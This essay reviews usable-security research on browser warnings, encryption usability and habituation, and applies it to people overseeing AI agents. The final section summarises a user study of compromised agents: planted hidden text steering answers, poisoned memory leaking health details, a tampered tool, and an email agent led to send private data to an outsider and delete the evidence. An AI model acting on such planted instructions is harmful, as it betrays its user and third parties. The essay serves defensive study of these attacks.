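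Warnings that interrupt people still work much better than passive indicators in the corner of the browser. In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people in a laboratory study. 79% of those who saw an interruptive warning heeded it. Only one participant heeded the passive warning, which left the page usable. In *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine and colleagues tested five certificate warnings on 100 people in a laboratory. Their two new designs worked better than existing browsers' warnings, but so many participants still behaved dangerously that the researchers suggested blocking unsafe connections outright and removing warnings from harmless situations.

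Results like these gave warnings a poor reputation. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) checked that reputation against what people did on their own computers, using data that Firefox and Chrome collected on more than 25 million warnings. The table compares its figures with the earlier laboratory results.

| Who saw the warning | Type of warning | Share who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Dhamija and colleagues' participants | Certificate | 68% accepted it unread |
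| Schechter and colleagues' role-players | Certificate, full page | 63% |
| The same study's customers using their own accounts | Certificate, full page | 36% |
| Firefox users in the field | Malware and phishing | About 10% |
| Chrome users in the field | Malware and phishing | About 25% |
| Firefox users in the field | Certificate | About 33% |
| Chrome users in the field | Certificate | 70.2% |

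The press drew opposite conclusions from the field data. WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013) based its headline on the worst figure, while TechCentral.ie's *Study finds Internet users actually heed browser warnings* based its headline on the others. The second headline more accurately describes the response to malware and phishing warnings, which most people obeyed in both browsers. These figures contradict the general claim that users ignore security warnings.

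Continuing past a warning is not always a mistake. Browsers also show certificate warnings when a site's owner has merely misconfigured it, and a user who knows the site may be right to continue. Akhawe and Felt acknowledged that the 70.2% rate of continuing in Chrome could mean that people were ignoring valid warnings, or that Chrome was annoying them with invalid ones and wearing out their attention. Researchers cannot use the rate to tell good judgement from carelessness unless they know how many of the warnings were false alarms.

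Familiarity with a site also affects how people respond to warnings. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) found that Chrome users continued past a fifth of malware warnings on average. They consistently heeded warnings about sites they had never visited, but were less predictable when they knew the site. An honest site can be hacked, just as the colleague's email account can, so warnings about familiar sites and people may matter most.

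### Why the laboratory looked worse

Role-playing accounts for part of the difference between laboratory and field results. In the bank experiment, 22 of 35 role-players entered a password despite the full-page warning, compared with 8 of 22 people using their own bank accounts. Across all three clues, the role-players behaved significantly less securely. Telling some role-players that their character cared about security made no significant difference.

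Even 8 in 22 may be too high. The researchers left out three people who said they entered their own passwords, because the software recorded no password from them. If all three had stopped at the warning, the share who continued would be 8 in 25, or 32%. That is close to the 33% for Firefox's certificate warning in the field, though the two warnings were different and the match may be a coincidence.

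The correction applies mainly to warnings. Thompson and colleagues note that people often continue past warnings in laboratory studies but do so less in real life. But in their own field experiment, millions of people carried on as usual when the company name was missing, much as the bank customers had without the lock. An agent's designer could reasonably expect an overseer to respond to a well-made interruption, but much less to a label at the edge of the screen.

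### What design can change

TechCentral.ie reports that Chrome's certificate warning took one click to get past, while Firefox's took three and showed a picture of a policeman. When Google tried Firefox's design in Chrome, the share of people who continued past the warning fell from 68% to 56%. The share in Firefox itself was 33%, so the warning's appearance accounted for only about a third of the gap. Other differences between the browsers and their users must explain the rest.

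Google then redesigned the warning more thoroughly. The designers wanted people to understand it, or at least to end up safe if they didn't. To promote the safe choice, they made its button prominent and the way past the warning less visible, an approach they called opinionated design. In a field experiment, the redesign raised the share of people who heeded the warning by nearly 30 percentage points. After Chrome 37 adopted it, the share among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62%, and millions more people chose the safe option each month.

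Comprehension improved much less, although it had been the main goal. A few years later, for *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Malkin and Egelman (2018) asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings as they encountered them. Their premise was that better design had made people more likely to heed warnings, but that many still did not understand them.

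Someone about to visit a fraudulent bank site may only need to obey the browser's warning. If she clicks the large button and leaves, she protects her password, even if she could not explain what a certificate is. This is the best argument against pessimism about warnings, and it does not depend on educating the public. It also means that researchers cannot measure understanding by whether people obey warnings. Someone overseeing an AI agent might refuse every action that the product marks in red and still have no idea how an email could have caused it.

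Browser designers can steer people towards safety by recommending that they leave a site, because leaving is almost always safe and usually inconveniences them little. Designers of agents often have no such option to recommend. If the manager refuses to let the assistant send the client a price list, the client does not get it, and the product may be unable to tell the client's request from one that the stranger planted. The product could make "Don't send" the large button, but the manager would then have to go against its advice whenever a real client wanted something. If the product recommends neither answer, her decision depends on how well she understands what she is being asked to approve.

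## Do people understand encryption when it is shown to them, and when it is hidden?

A browser warning can protect people who don't understand it by deterring them from visiting a dangerous page. But users of early email encryption had to protect their messages themselves, and if they misunderstood how the encryption worked, the protection usually failed.

They had to grasp public-key cryptography. Each person has a pair of keys, which are very long numbers. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, and only the matching private key can unscramble it. If the sales manager wants to send her client a confidential price list, she needs the client's public key. If she used her own, only she could read the message. She can also sign the message with her private key, and the client can then use her public key to check that it came from her and that nobody altered it.

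### Twelve campaign volunteers

In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) tested whether ordinary email users could sign and encrypt email with PGP 5.0, a popular encryption program. They chose it because its interface was good by the usual standards, with buttons showing locks and envelopes, and its makers advertised it as suitable for novices. The twelve participants were experienced email users, but none could describe public-key cryptography beforehand. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send the candidate's secret itinerary, signed and encrypted, to five colleagues. A researcher replied on the colleagues' behalf.

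Four participants managed it, two of them only after fairly explicit hints from their pretend colleagues. Seven people at first encrypted the itinerary with only their own public keys, so their colleagues couldn't read it. The program's pictures may have encouraged this mistake by showing ordinary keys, which both lock and unlock. Another participant created five new key pairs, one for each colleague.

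These errors wasted time but kept the itinerary secret. However, three people sent it unencrypted while exploring how the program worked. Two realised their mistake immediately. The third seems to have believed that encryption happened automatically.

PGP had a kind of trust label, which rated each key's validity and how far the user trusted its owner. Eight participants fetched their colleagues' keys from a public server where anyone could post a key under any name. Only three wondered aloud whether the keys were genuine, and none of those three used the labels. Two of those three were nearly out of time, so this is weak evidence that labels don't work, but it does suggest that few people think to ask whether a key is genuine, which is what the labels were meant to help them judge.

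Whitten and Tygar put much of the trouble down to security itself. They listed five properties that make it hard to design for, and all five apply to someone supervising an agent:

| Property | What it means | The sales manager's case |
|---|---|---|
| Unmotivated user | Security is a secondary goal | She wants her email answered |
| Abstraction | Security depends on abstract rules, which come naturally to programmers but not to many other people | She knows which clients may have price lists but has never written it down as a rule |
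| Lack of feedback | Security settings are hard to summarise, and only the user knows what she really wants | Her screen looks the same whether or not code protects the customer list |
| Barn door | After even a brief exposure, nobody can be sure that a secret is still secret | She cannot take back a customer list once it has gone |
| Weakest link | An attacker needs only one mistake | One careless approval can undo a morning of careful ones |

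### The same mistake in 2015

Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, repeated the exercise with Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP encryption to webmail services such as Gmail. They recruited ten pairs of friends, all students, and put the two friends in each pair in separate rooms. One had to send the other tax details, including a social security number, and the other had to send back a confirmation code.

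Only one of the ten pairs succeeded. They needed the full 45 minutes, and they were the only pair with a member who had studied public-key cryptography. In seven pairs, including the successful one, somebody encrypted a message with the sender's own public key, the same mistake seven people made in 1999. One participant gave up on the proper method and emailed his friend his private key and its password, which would let anyone who intercepted the email read messages encrypted for him. Another added the secret details, unencrypted, above the encrypted block. One sender told the researchers, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called." Some recipients did not know what the encrypted message was, and one thought it was a picture that had been garbled in transit.

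The success rates of the two studies are not really comparable, because the students had half the time or less and both people in each pair were beginners, whereas the volunteers in 1999 were writing to a researcher who knew the program. The same misunderstanding persisted through sixteen years of new software, which is more telling. Moving the buttons into the webmail page made encryption easier to reach but not easier to understand. The students also had explicit instructions to encrypt, so the experiment did not test whether they would have thought to do so.

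### How much should the software show?

One possible solution is for the software to manage the keys. Ruoti, Kim and colleagues tried this in *Confused Johnny* (2013) with Private Webmail (Pwm), a program that worked inside Gmail, got the keys from a server, and encrypted a message when the user clicked a button.

People found Pwm easy to use but did not always understand what it was doing. *Private Webmail 2.0* (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, 2015), a later study of an improved version, reports that about a tenth of Pwm's users accidentally sent a sensitive email without encrypting it. All of them noticed right after pressing "Send", when it was too late. Pwm also worked so fast that many people wondered whether it had done anything, and some were unsure who could read the encrypted emails.

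*Confused Johnny* also tested a separate desktop program, Message Protector, which displayed the ciphertext (the scrambled message) and had users paste it into an email themselves. Its users made fewer mistakes and did better on a quiz about how the protection worked. About half the participants preferred it, and the researchers inferred that people trusted encryption more when they could watch it happen and take part. If the researchers were right, automating encryption made Pwm easy to use but also confusing.

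But Message Protector both showed the ciphertext and ran as a separate program, while Pwm did neither. In *Leading Johnny to Water*, Atwater, Bocovich and colleagues (2015) built new tools to test these two differences separately. Each of their 36 participants used both a standalone program and a browser extension. The extension showed the ciphertext to half of them and hid it from the other half.

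Seeing the ciphertext made no apparent difference to trust. Only one participant expressed concern about the version that hid it, and 69% trusted the extension and the standalone program equally. Ten of the eleven people who trusted one more chose the standalone program, mostly because it was not part of the browser. Some thought it was offline and so could not leak their messages. In fact, it contacted a server just as the extension did, and browsers generally restrict extensions more tightly than a computer restricts desktop programs. A browser warning during installation may also have made some people trust the extension less. Still, 81% preferred the extension, mainly because they could use it without leaving Gmail.

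Both studies found that some people trust a separate program more, but they differ on why and on how many people would choose one. Their results on mistakes are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Three of Atwater and colleagues' participants, or 8%, sent secrets in plain text while using the extension, which is close to the figure for Pwm. Two of them overlooked both the encryption checkbox and a button labelled "Send Unencrypted". The third encrypted the message properly and then added an unencrypted copy.

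Trust is different from understanding, though, and Atwater and colleagues did not set out to compare quiz answers or mistakes, where *Confused Johnny* had also reported differences. The improved version, Pwm 2.0, provided a better test. Of 51 participants, 27 used a version that encrypted and sent a message in one step, while 24 used an otherwise identical version that displayed the ciphertext first. One person in the automatic group and two in the manual group sent secrets unencrypted, and the groups' answers about the protection did not differ significantly. The team had earlier suggested showing people the ciphertext, but now concluded that doing so had no benefit. However, they calculated that they would have needed 387 people in each group to detect even a ten-percentage-point difference between the groups, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

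Other changes to Pwm seem to have helped a good deal. The rate of mistakes fell from about 10% to 2% (six in 306 tasks). Ruoti and colleagues added a line above each new message stating whether it was encrypted, and relabelled Gmail's ordinary send button "Send unencrypted". They also added short tutorials beside the part of the screen the user was working on. Nearly everyone in the earlier study had ignored a video on the website, but 92% of participants completed the introductory tutorial. When a user sent an encrypted message, the program paused for three-quarters of a second per recipient and displayed a line such as "Encrypting for bob@gmail.com".

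Afterwards, 84% of participants correctly identified who could read their messages. Fewer understood whether the program protected a message from alteration (76%) or proved who had sent it (63%), although the tutorials covered both. Because the designers made all these changes together, we cannot tell which ones worked. The participants were mostly students who spent an hour or less with the program and faced no attacker.

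Still, these results suggest that the kind of information on the screen matters more than the amount. Ciphertext is direct evidence of encryption, but it doesn't help with any question an ordinary user has. "Encrypting for bob@gmail.com" is more useful because it shows who the encryption is for while the user still has Bob in mind. Letting the manager inspect an agent's data labels would be something like showing her ciphertext. She might learn more from a line above the draft stating that the assistant chose the attachment after reading three outside emails.

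The pause is artificial, since the encryption takes almost no time. The displayed line is true here, but a program that encrypted nothing could show the same line for the same three-quarters of a second, and the user would feel equally reassured.

### Encryption that nobody has to switch on

In April 2016, WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for about a billion people through a software update. End-to-end encryption means only the devices at each end of a conversation can read the messages, so the company carrying them cannot. The app creates and fetches the keys itself, so users did not have to learn anything. They saw a notice about the change in each new conversation.

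*In Encryption We Don't Trust* (Dechand, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews about mobile messaging with eleven people in Germany in 2015, before the update. About nine months after the update, the researchers interviewed eleven more people and four of the original group. They asked everyone to draw how a message reaches a friend and mark where somebody could listen in.

Most interviewees didn't know that WhatsApp encrypted their messages. Many remembered the encryption notice when the interviewer brought it up, but they had ignored or misunderstood it. Almost all of them thought that ordinary text messages, which have no end-to-end encryption, were safer than WhatsApp. They distrusted the internet and thought that text messages rarely crossed a border. They had a fairly good idea of who might want to eavesdrop, but they overestimated what an eavesdropper could do. Some believed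 that a skilled neighbour could break the encryption, and they generally thought that no technology could stop someone who knew enough.

The four returning participants were more aware of encryption than the newcomers, probably because their first interview had prompted them to think about it. An on-screen notice had not had that effect on most other people. The study included too few interviews to show how common these beliefs are, but it does show that they exist and how people reason their way to them.

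Abu-Salma, Danilova and colleagues found much the same ideas in a larger set of interviews in Britain, reported in *Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools*. They spoke to 60 people, most of them for about an hour and a half. The vast majority did not understand end-to-end encryption, and most thought it would not stop a powerful or knowledgeable attacker. Participants judged an app's security by things that had little to do with security, such as how many people used the app and how good its calls sounded.

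The interviewers also showed participants a scorecard from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that rated messaging apps on seven security properties. Participants misunderstood four of them. The other three gave an app credit for documenting its design, publishing its code and having outsiders audit it. Participants understood these well enough but saw them as weaknesses, because they assumed that security depends on keeping the workings secret. An accurate, legible trust label for AI agents could mislead people in the same way if their idea of how security works differs from the designers'.

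Browser users tended to overestimate how much the padlock protected them, whereas most of these participants underestimated the protection encryption gives. *Improving Mental Models Of End To End Encrypted Communications* (2020), a set of conference slides, describes some people who think encryption protects them from everything and others who think anyone who works in IT can break it. A campaign that simply urged people to trust encryption more, or less, would make one of these groups worse off.

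### Where a wrong idea does harm

WhatsApp protects a message whether or not the sender believes encryption works. The volunteer in 1999 exposed a secret because he thought PGP encrypted his email automatically. The same belief about WhatsApp today would be correct. It was dangerous with PGP only because users had to encrypt messages themselves.

Automation solved the problem of adoption only in a limited sense. WhatsApp encrypted the messages of people who already used it, rather than persuading people to choose encryption. Abu-Salma and colleagues found that having friends on other apps was a bigger obstacle to their participants' use of secure apps than difficulty of use, and a better interface would not have fixed that. The misunderstandings that remain may be harmless except where the user still has a decision to make.

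The part about decisions holds up better, but the decisions are easy to overlook because many are made outside the app. Someone who thinks text messages are safer than WhatsApp may send a bank password by text, and no setting in WhatsApp can prevent it. Participants in Britain tended to share sensitive information by voice call, whichever app they were using, or to disguise it. Abu-Salma, Redmiles and colleagues suggest in *Exploring User Mental Models of End-to-End Encrypted Communication Tools* that the main challenge may now be keeping people who have encrypted apps from sending sensitive information through something less secure, rather than getting people to adopt the apps.

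Users of the app also have to decide whether to check their contacts' keys. WhatsApp gets each contact's public key from the company's server, and if the server supplied an attacker's key instead, the attacker could read the messages and pass them on without either person noticing. Two people can rule this out by scanning a code on each other's phones or comparing a 60-digit number. *Is That You, Alice?* (Vaziripour et al., 2017) tested 36 pairs of people on similar checks in WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger. An average of 14% found and completed the check when the researchers had only warned them about possible threats, compared with 79% when the researchers also explained why it mattered. Most people could therefore do the check once told to, but it took them a long time, and it remained unclear whether they connected it with the protection it gives.

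People with more at stake pay closer attention but may still misunderstand what they see. In a message to a developers' mailing list about a study of high-risk users, Halpin (2017) reports that these users know whom they are defending against and notice when a contact's key changes, but often misinterpret what the software is doing. A changed key can mean that an attacker is intercepting messages, though more often the contact has just bought a new phone.

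The sales manager makes both kinds of decision. She may approve a reply inside the assistant, or she may read its summary and phone the packaging supplier, which no approval rule would catch. But the software can help her less than an encryption program could. A message either is or is not encrypted for Bob, and the program can show which on the button. Her draft reply mixes material from several sources, so neither "trusted" nor "untrusted" accurately describes the whole. If the screen listed every part separately, she would have to work out for herself how far to trust the whole reply.

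Encrypted messaging apps also deliver the sender's own words, whereas the manager reads the stranger's claims in the assistant's words. A WhatsApp user who wrongly thinks an encrypted message must be honest can at least see who wrote it, and may know not to trust that person.

The biggest difference between encrypted messaging and AI agents is how much harm automatic protection can do. WhatsApp could encrypt everything because encrypting a harmless message does no damage, but an agent that refused everything untrusted would block much of its user's ordinary work, as the tests of label-based systems showed. Some protections for agents can still be automatic. If program code never lets the customer list leave the firm, it protects the manager even if she has never heard of the rule or believes that any clever hacker could get round it.

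## Why do people stop paying attention to repeated warnings?

When program code cannot determine whether to let something through, an agent has to ask its user or show her a label, possibly many times a day. The sales manager might read the first message carefully but dismiss the hundredth without looking, even if it is the one about the customer list. Researchers usually attribute this to habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. But people also ignore warnings because they are tired, have decided to ignore them, or never understood them, and each of these causes needs a different remedy.

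### Four reasons for ignoring a warning

Habituation is a basic kind of learning in which an animal stops reacting to something harmless that it keeps meeting, which saves its energy for things that matter. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) cites research that found habituation in every organism studied, including single-celled ones. It happens without any decision and usually without awareness. The paper distinguishes it from habit, an action people learn because it gets them something, such as clicking "OK" to get back to work. Habituation can keep the manager from noticing the warning at all, before any habit affects what she does next.

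The standard definition, which *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects* quotes, excludes tired senses and tired muscles. A tired person responds less to everything, whereas a habituated person responds less to one thing and perks up when something new appears. An experimenter can use this difference, along with a few others, to separate the four explanations:

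| Why she ignores the warning | What an experiment would show | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Her response weakens with repetition, but recovers after a rest or when something new appears | Showing the warning less often, or changing how it looks |
| Fatigue | Her response to new things weakens as well | Breaks and shorter sessions |
| A reasoned decision | She can explain the warning and why she continued, and she behaves differently when false alarms are rarer | Fewer false alarms |
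| Never having understood it | Her response is poor from the start, and she cannot explain the warning | Clearer wording, or taking the decision away from her |

Few early studies were designed to make these distinctions. Vance and colleagues list eleven experiments on habituation to security warnings, and in seven of them the researchers inferred habituation without measuring it. Later authors cited the bank customers who logged in despite a full-page warning as evidence of habituation, although that experiment had not varied how often people saw the warning. In another study on the list, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those blamed their daily exposure to warnings. They could have become habituated, or sensibly judged that most warnings are false.

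Reading times are also ambiguous evidence of inattention. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. People don't need 15 seconds to reread a message they already know, so the faster response does harm only if they would also miss a change in the message.

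### Looking for habituation in the brain

When someone sees the same picture again, parts of the brain usually respond less than before, an effect called repetition suppression. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, looked for this effect with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen levels. They found that the response in the brain's visual processing areas dropped by a large amount after only the second exposure to a warning, and dropped further after that.

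They also designed a polymorphic warning, which changes its appearance each time. Of the twelve variations they tried, four held attention best: adding a symbol, turning the background red, and making the warning jiggle or zoom in. People habituated less to the changing warning than to an ordinary one, both in the scanner and in a separate experiment that tracked their mouse movements.

In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) showed 22 people twenty security warnings and twenty screenshots of ordinary software six times each. To check for fatigue, they mixed in another twenty screenshots that appeared only once. The brain's response to the repeated images kept falling through all six showings. General tiredness does not explain the decline, because new images still produced a stronger response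 than the last showing of the repeated ones in almost every brain region the researchers examined.

Warnings produced more activity than ordinary screenshots in some brain regions, including one associated with anticipating something bad. But the extra activity also shrank with repetition. The participants apparently recognised the warnings as unpleasant but still habituated to them.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tested whether a night's rest restores people's attention to repeated warnings. They scanned 15 people at the same time each day for five days while tracking their eyes. Each person saw 40 warnings four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half the warnings always looked the same, and the other half varied among four versions. People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered overnight from only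 part of the previous day's decline. The changing warnings held attention better throughout the week, but they did not improve the overnight recovery.

### What a scan can and cannot show

People cannot report a loss of attention they haven't noticed, so brain imaging can detect what a questionnaire would miss. Imaging also shows that the decline occurs in areas that process visual information, which suggests that people may not take in a repeated warning fully enough to notice anything new in it.

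A brain scan cannot show that a weaker response to repeated warnings is bad for security. Someone could recognise a familiar warning with little effort and still choose the safe option every time. Kirwan and colleagues found much the same decline for pictures of ordinary software, and scientists still disagree about its cause. Nerve cells may not have recovered since the last showing, the brain may be correctly predicting what it will see, or both.

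Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, conclude from the same five-day experiment that the root cause of habituation is an involuntary response of the brain rather than "willful carelessness". That is a reasonable explanation for the loss of attention, but it doesn't establish why people outside the scanner ignore warnings. The participants lay on their backs and rated the severity of 260 images a day, each shown for three seconds. They had nothing to protect and no warning to obey. The eye tracker gave results similar to the scanner's, so later researchers could measure habituation more cheaply at an ordinary desk.

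### Three weeks of app permissions

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues ran a second experiment, on people's own phones, to find out whether fading attention leads to worse decisions. They built an app store and told students it had nothing to do with the research team. Every weekday for three weeks, each student had to install and rank three apps from it. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as recording audio at any time or deleting photos, and the students had to pass a quiz on these before starting.

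The analysis covered 102 students, who saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day. One group always saw the same design, in which only the list of permissions changed. The other group saw warnings drawn from 16 designs, half of them animated.

| Warning design | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changing | 87% | 76% |

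In the team's statistical model, each additional warning cut the odds of rejecting a risky app only slightly, by about 2.7% with the constant design and about 1.2% with the changing one. But a typical student saw about seventy warnings, so these small reductions added up.

The quiz makes it unlikely that the students had never understood the warnings, and five a day is too few to tire anyone. A reasoned decision is harder to rule out. Nobody was harmed after installing a risky app, so students may have learned that these warnings were empty. The researchers reply that the apps were just as harmless for the group with changing warnings, which stayed much more careful. So appearance clearly mattered. But that group's rejection rate also fell, by 11 percentage points, and the experiment cannot show how much of either decline came from fading attention and how much from learning that nothing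 bad happened. An animated warning may also look more serious than a still one.

More than a third of the warnings in this experiment included a risky permission. Real dangers are much rarer in ordinary life, so people have even more chances to learn that they can ignore a warning.

### Ignoring a warning you have never seen

People may also be habituated to a warning before they first see it. Böhme and Köpsell found signs of this in *Trained to Accept?* (2010), a field experiment that showed versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users accepted more readily when the dialog looked more like a software licence agreement, the long legal text that most people accept unread. They suggested that an automatic response to such agreements "seems to spill over" into decisions about safety and privacy. This was their interpretation, which the experiment did not test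 directly because it did not control how many licence agreements users had seen.

Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested whether dismissing routine notifications affects how people respond to a security warning. They recruited 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons, with ten seconds for each. After each picture, a small box in the style of the Firefox browser showed the person's score, and they had to click to continue. Once per participant, a security warning appeared instead of the score box. Half the participants saw it after their first picture, before any score boxes, and the other half saw it after their fifteenth, when they had dismissed fourteen.

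The researchers used four warnings. Two looked like the score box: a request for the user's location and a request to install a browser extension. The other two, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet that contained macros (small programs), looked quite different. Converted from odds to percentages, the results were roughly these:

| Warning | Allowed it when it came first | Allowed it after fourteen score boxes |
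|---|---|---|
| Location request (similar) | 25% | 46% |
| Extension request (similar) | 25% | 39% |
| Saving a program (different) | 3% | 3% |
| Opening a spreadsheet with macros (different) | 13% | 8% |

Only the increase for the location request is convincing. The increase for the extension request is just significant in a one-sided test, and the small drop for spreadsheets could easily be chance. People also answered the location request more than a second faster after fourteen score boxes.

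To check for fatigue, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. People reacted about as quickly whether the duck appeared early or late, so they were not simply worn out. But they may have become absorbed in the game or learned where to click. The warnings also differed in subject, and a request to save a program may have seemed out of place in a picture-sorting task. Appearance is still the most likely explanation for why people responded differently to the warnings, but it is not the only one.

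A later paper, also called *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and another fMRI study. It concludes that the carry-over happens even when people can consciously tell a warning from an ordinary notification, and that making warnings look different or require a different response reduces it. This conflicts with the advice of software companies, which encourage designers to make every message look alike so that people can use new programs without having to learn them. Vance, Eargle and colleagues cite an analysis of 40,191 Android users, who received an average of 26 notifications a day. If most of these look like security warnings, people who dismiss them get used to dismissing security warnings too.

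### Making people look at the part that matters

Changing a warning's design draws attention to the warning as a whole, but the sign of danger is often a single detail, such as the name of the company that made a program. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested ways of drawing attention to such details. They had people answer the same dialog many times rapidly, then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed the change immediately, according to a summary by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues.

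Some of the Bravo-Lillo team's designs only highlighted the important field. Others made people deal with the field before they could continue, for instance by typing out its contents, and these worked better. Everyone in that experiment had seen the dialog many times, so the team could not tell how much repetition had weakened each design. They repeated the experiment with four levels of exposure in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014). With an ordinary dialog, more repetition cut the share of people who noticed the change to about a third. Repetition also weakened every design that let people respond without interacting with the field, while the designs that required interaction remained effective.

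This is the most encouraging result in habituation research because it concerns whether people notice a specific change, not just whether they look at the warning. But the method slows people down every time, even when nothing is wrong. It also guarantees only that people have handled the information, so the manager could type "packaging supplier" correctly into a box and still not realise that a stranger had chosen the recipient.

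### When ignoring a warning makes sense

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users who reject security advice are making a rational economic choice. Following the advice takes everyone time every day, but it protects only the few people who would otherwise have come to harm. He calculated that if users spent one minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing, their time would be worth about a hundred times the total losses from phishing. The externality in the title is the users' time, which the people giving the advice treat as free because they don't have to pay for it.

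Herley's argument applies well to frequent warnings about small, recoverable losses, particularly when almost all the warnings are false alarms. But comparing averages hides how uneven the harm is. A thousand people can easily bear losing a few minutes each, while one person who loses her savings may not recover. An average also includes only the kinds of loss that somebody has measured, so it can leave out a rare disaster that hasn't happened yet.

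Harm can also fall on people who had no say in the decision. If the manager approves a reply with the customer list attached, she saves a few seconds and her customers lose their privacy. Her choice may be rational for her but bad overall. This too is an externality, but here the user imposes it on others. Neither objection makes false alarms useful, but both are reasons to pay attention to the few warnings that could prevent serious harm. People can do that only if the other warnings are rare enough.

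Habituation complicates Herley's account, because someone who has stopped noticing a warning is no longer weighing whether it's worth the effort to heed. She might have sensibly decided months ago to ignore a run of false alarms, but would heed a real one if she noticed it. A more striking design could help her notice, but it wouldn't help someone who reads every warning and correctly concludes that most aren't worth her time.

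### A label on every reply

None of these experiments involved an AI agent, so applying their results to agents is inference. Because trust labels spread so widely, the manager would see the same small mark on nearly every reply, and nearly always nothing bad would follow. People habituate under those conditions, so she could stop noticing the mark even if she knew exactly what it meant. The students' decisions got worse with fewer than five warnings a day, and an assistant could easily produce that many replies in an hour. The mark would also be easier to overlook than the students' warnings, because she wouldn't have to click anything.

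Changing the label's appearance would probably be a poor solution, because the manager has to recognise it at a glance, so it needs to look the same every day. A warning can vary in colour and movement because people read its text each time. Making her type something before she could read each reply would hold her attention, but it would also use up most of the time the assistant saves her.

The carry-over experiments suggest that if the approval prompt for sending a file used the same colours and layout as the label, the manager might learn to ignore the prompt too after weeks of harmless labels. A designer could reduce that risk by making the prompt look and work differently. It would probably also help to show the label only when a reply's origin should change what she does, for example when the assistant recommends sending something outside the firm. But the software would then have to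 identify those replies, and a label that records only where text came from does not contain enough information for that.

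## Can people tell when an agent's output should not be trusted?

If software cannot pick out the replies whose origin matters, the sales manager has to spot them herself. Researchers have recently begun to test how well people do this by having them use or supervise agents that produce bad results or encounter manipulative web pages. Participants missed many of the problems, but the experiments differ in what was wrong with the output, and none of the agents showed its user a trust boundary.

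### Nine compromised agents

In the largest experiment, Li and colleagues gave each of 303 participants three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job applicant, planning a trip or answering email. Each session took about 40 minutes. Most participants used AI frequently, and nearly nine in ten had a degree.

Each of the nine tasks contained an attack. In five, hidden or planted text in something the agent read steered its answer. In three others, the attack interfered with the agent's memory or stored knowledge, for instance by letting private health details from one errand leak into the next. In the last, a tampered tool made one travel company look more expensive than it was.

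Li and colleagues also use the phrase "trust boundary", but to mean three things that users take for granted: that the agent reads genuine information, keeps its memory accurate, and uses its tools the way it appears to. Participants had no labels showing which output came from outside, so they had to judge by whether the result looked right.

Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning:

- a static notice, shown once at the start
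- a persistent reminder, which put a small icon and a warning beside every reply
- an interruptive alert, which stopped the work when the agent produced something suspicious and made the user acknowledge it

People then filled in a questionnaire on each task, saying whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable and, if so, what. They reported something in 8.6% of cases with the static notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. They correctly described the attack in 2.7% of cases with the static notice and 17.2% with the alert.

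### What the warnings changed

Only 24% of people noticed the static notice, which partly explains its poor result. Li and colleagues conclude that a good warning has to interrupt. The reminder and the alert clearly did better than the notice, but the gap between those two, 20% versus 25%, could easily be chance. The browser studies found a much bigger advantage for interruption. Perhaps 40 minutes was too short for anyone in this study to start ignoring an icon.

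The alert helped most when people could check the result quickly. On a cover letter task where the attack left an oddly spelled word, 6.3% of people spotted something with the notice and 40% with the alert. On a web search task, the figures were 9.8% and 50%. But on the email task, the closest to the manager's morning, the share rose only from 9.3% to 15%. That attack made the agent send private information to an outsider and then delete both the request and the reply, so there may have been little left to find. The alert group had only about twenty people per task, so 15% is about three people.

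People who missed an attack often said they trusted AI more afterwards, especially if they had seen reminders or alerts. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". In the alert group, those who missed the attack rated the experience 4.59 out of 5 for pleasantness, compared with 3.96 for those who noticed something. The higher ratings came from people the alert had failed to help, though Li and colleagues take the ratings as a sign that people welcome useful friction.

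The manager could make the same mistake. If her assistant occasionally flags something, she may conclude that it is watching for problems and that anything it doesn't flag is safe. One of the bank customers in the login study wrongly trusted his picture in the same way.

### Problems with the figures

Li and colleagues counted "unsure" as noticing an attack. Every task contained an attack, so they could not measure false alarms, and someone who answered "unsure" every time would have got a perfect score. An alert that merely made people nervous would therefore seem to make them better at detecting attacks.

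The answers to the follow-up question suggest that the alert did more than make people suspicious. When people reported something unusual, they correctly described the attack about a third of the time with the notice and about two-thirds of the time with the alert. Suspicion alone should have lowered that share. But the alert may have directed them to the attack, and because every task contained one, the alert could hardly be wrong. A real product would need a detector to trigger the alert, and the commercial detector tested on matched emails did little better than chance.

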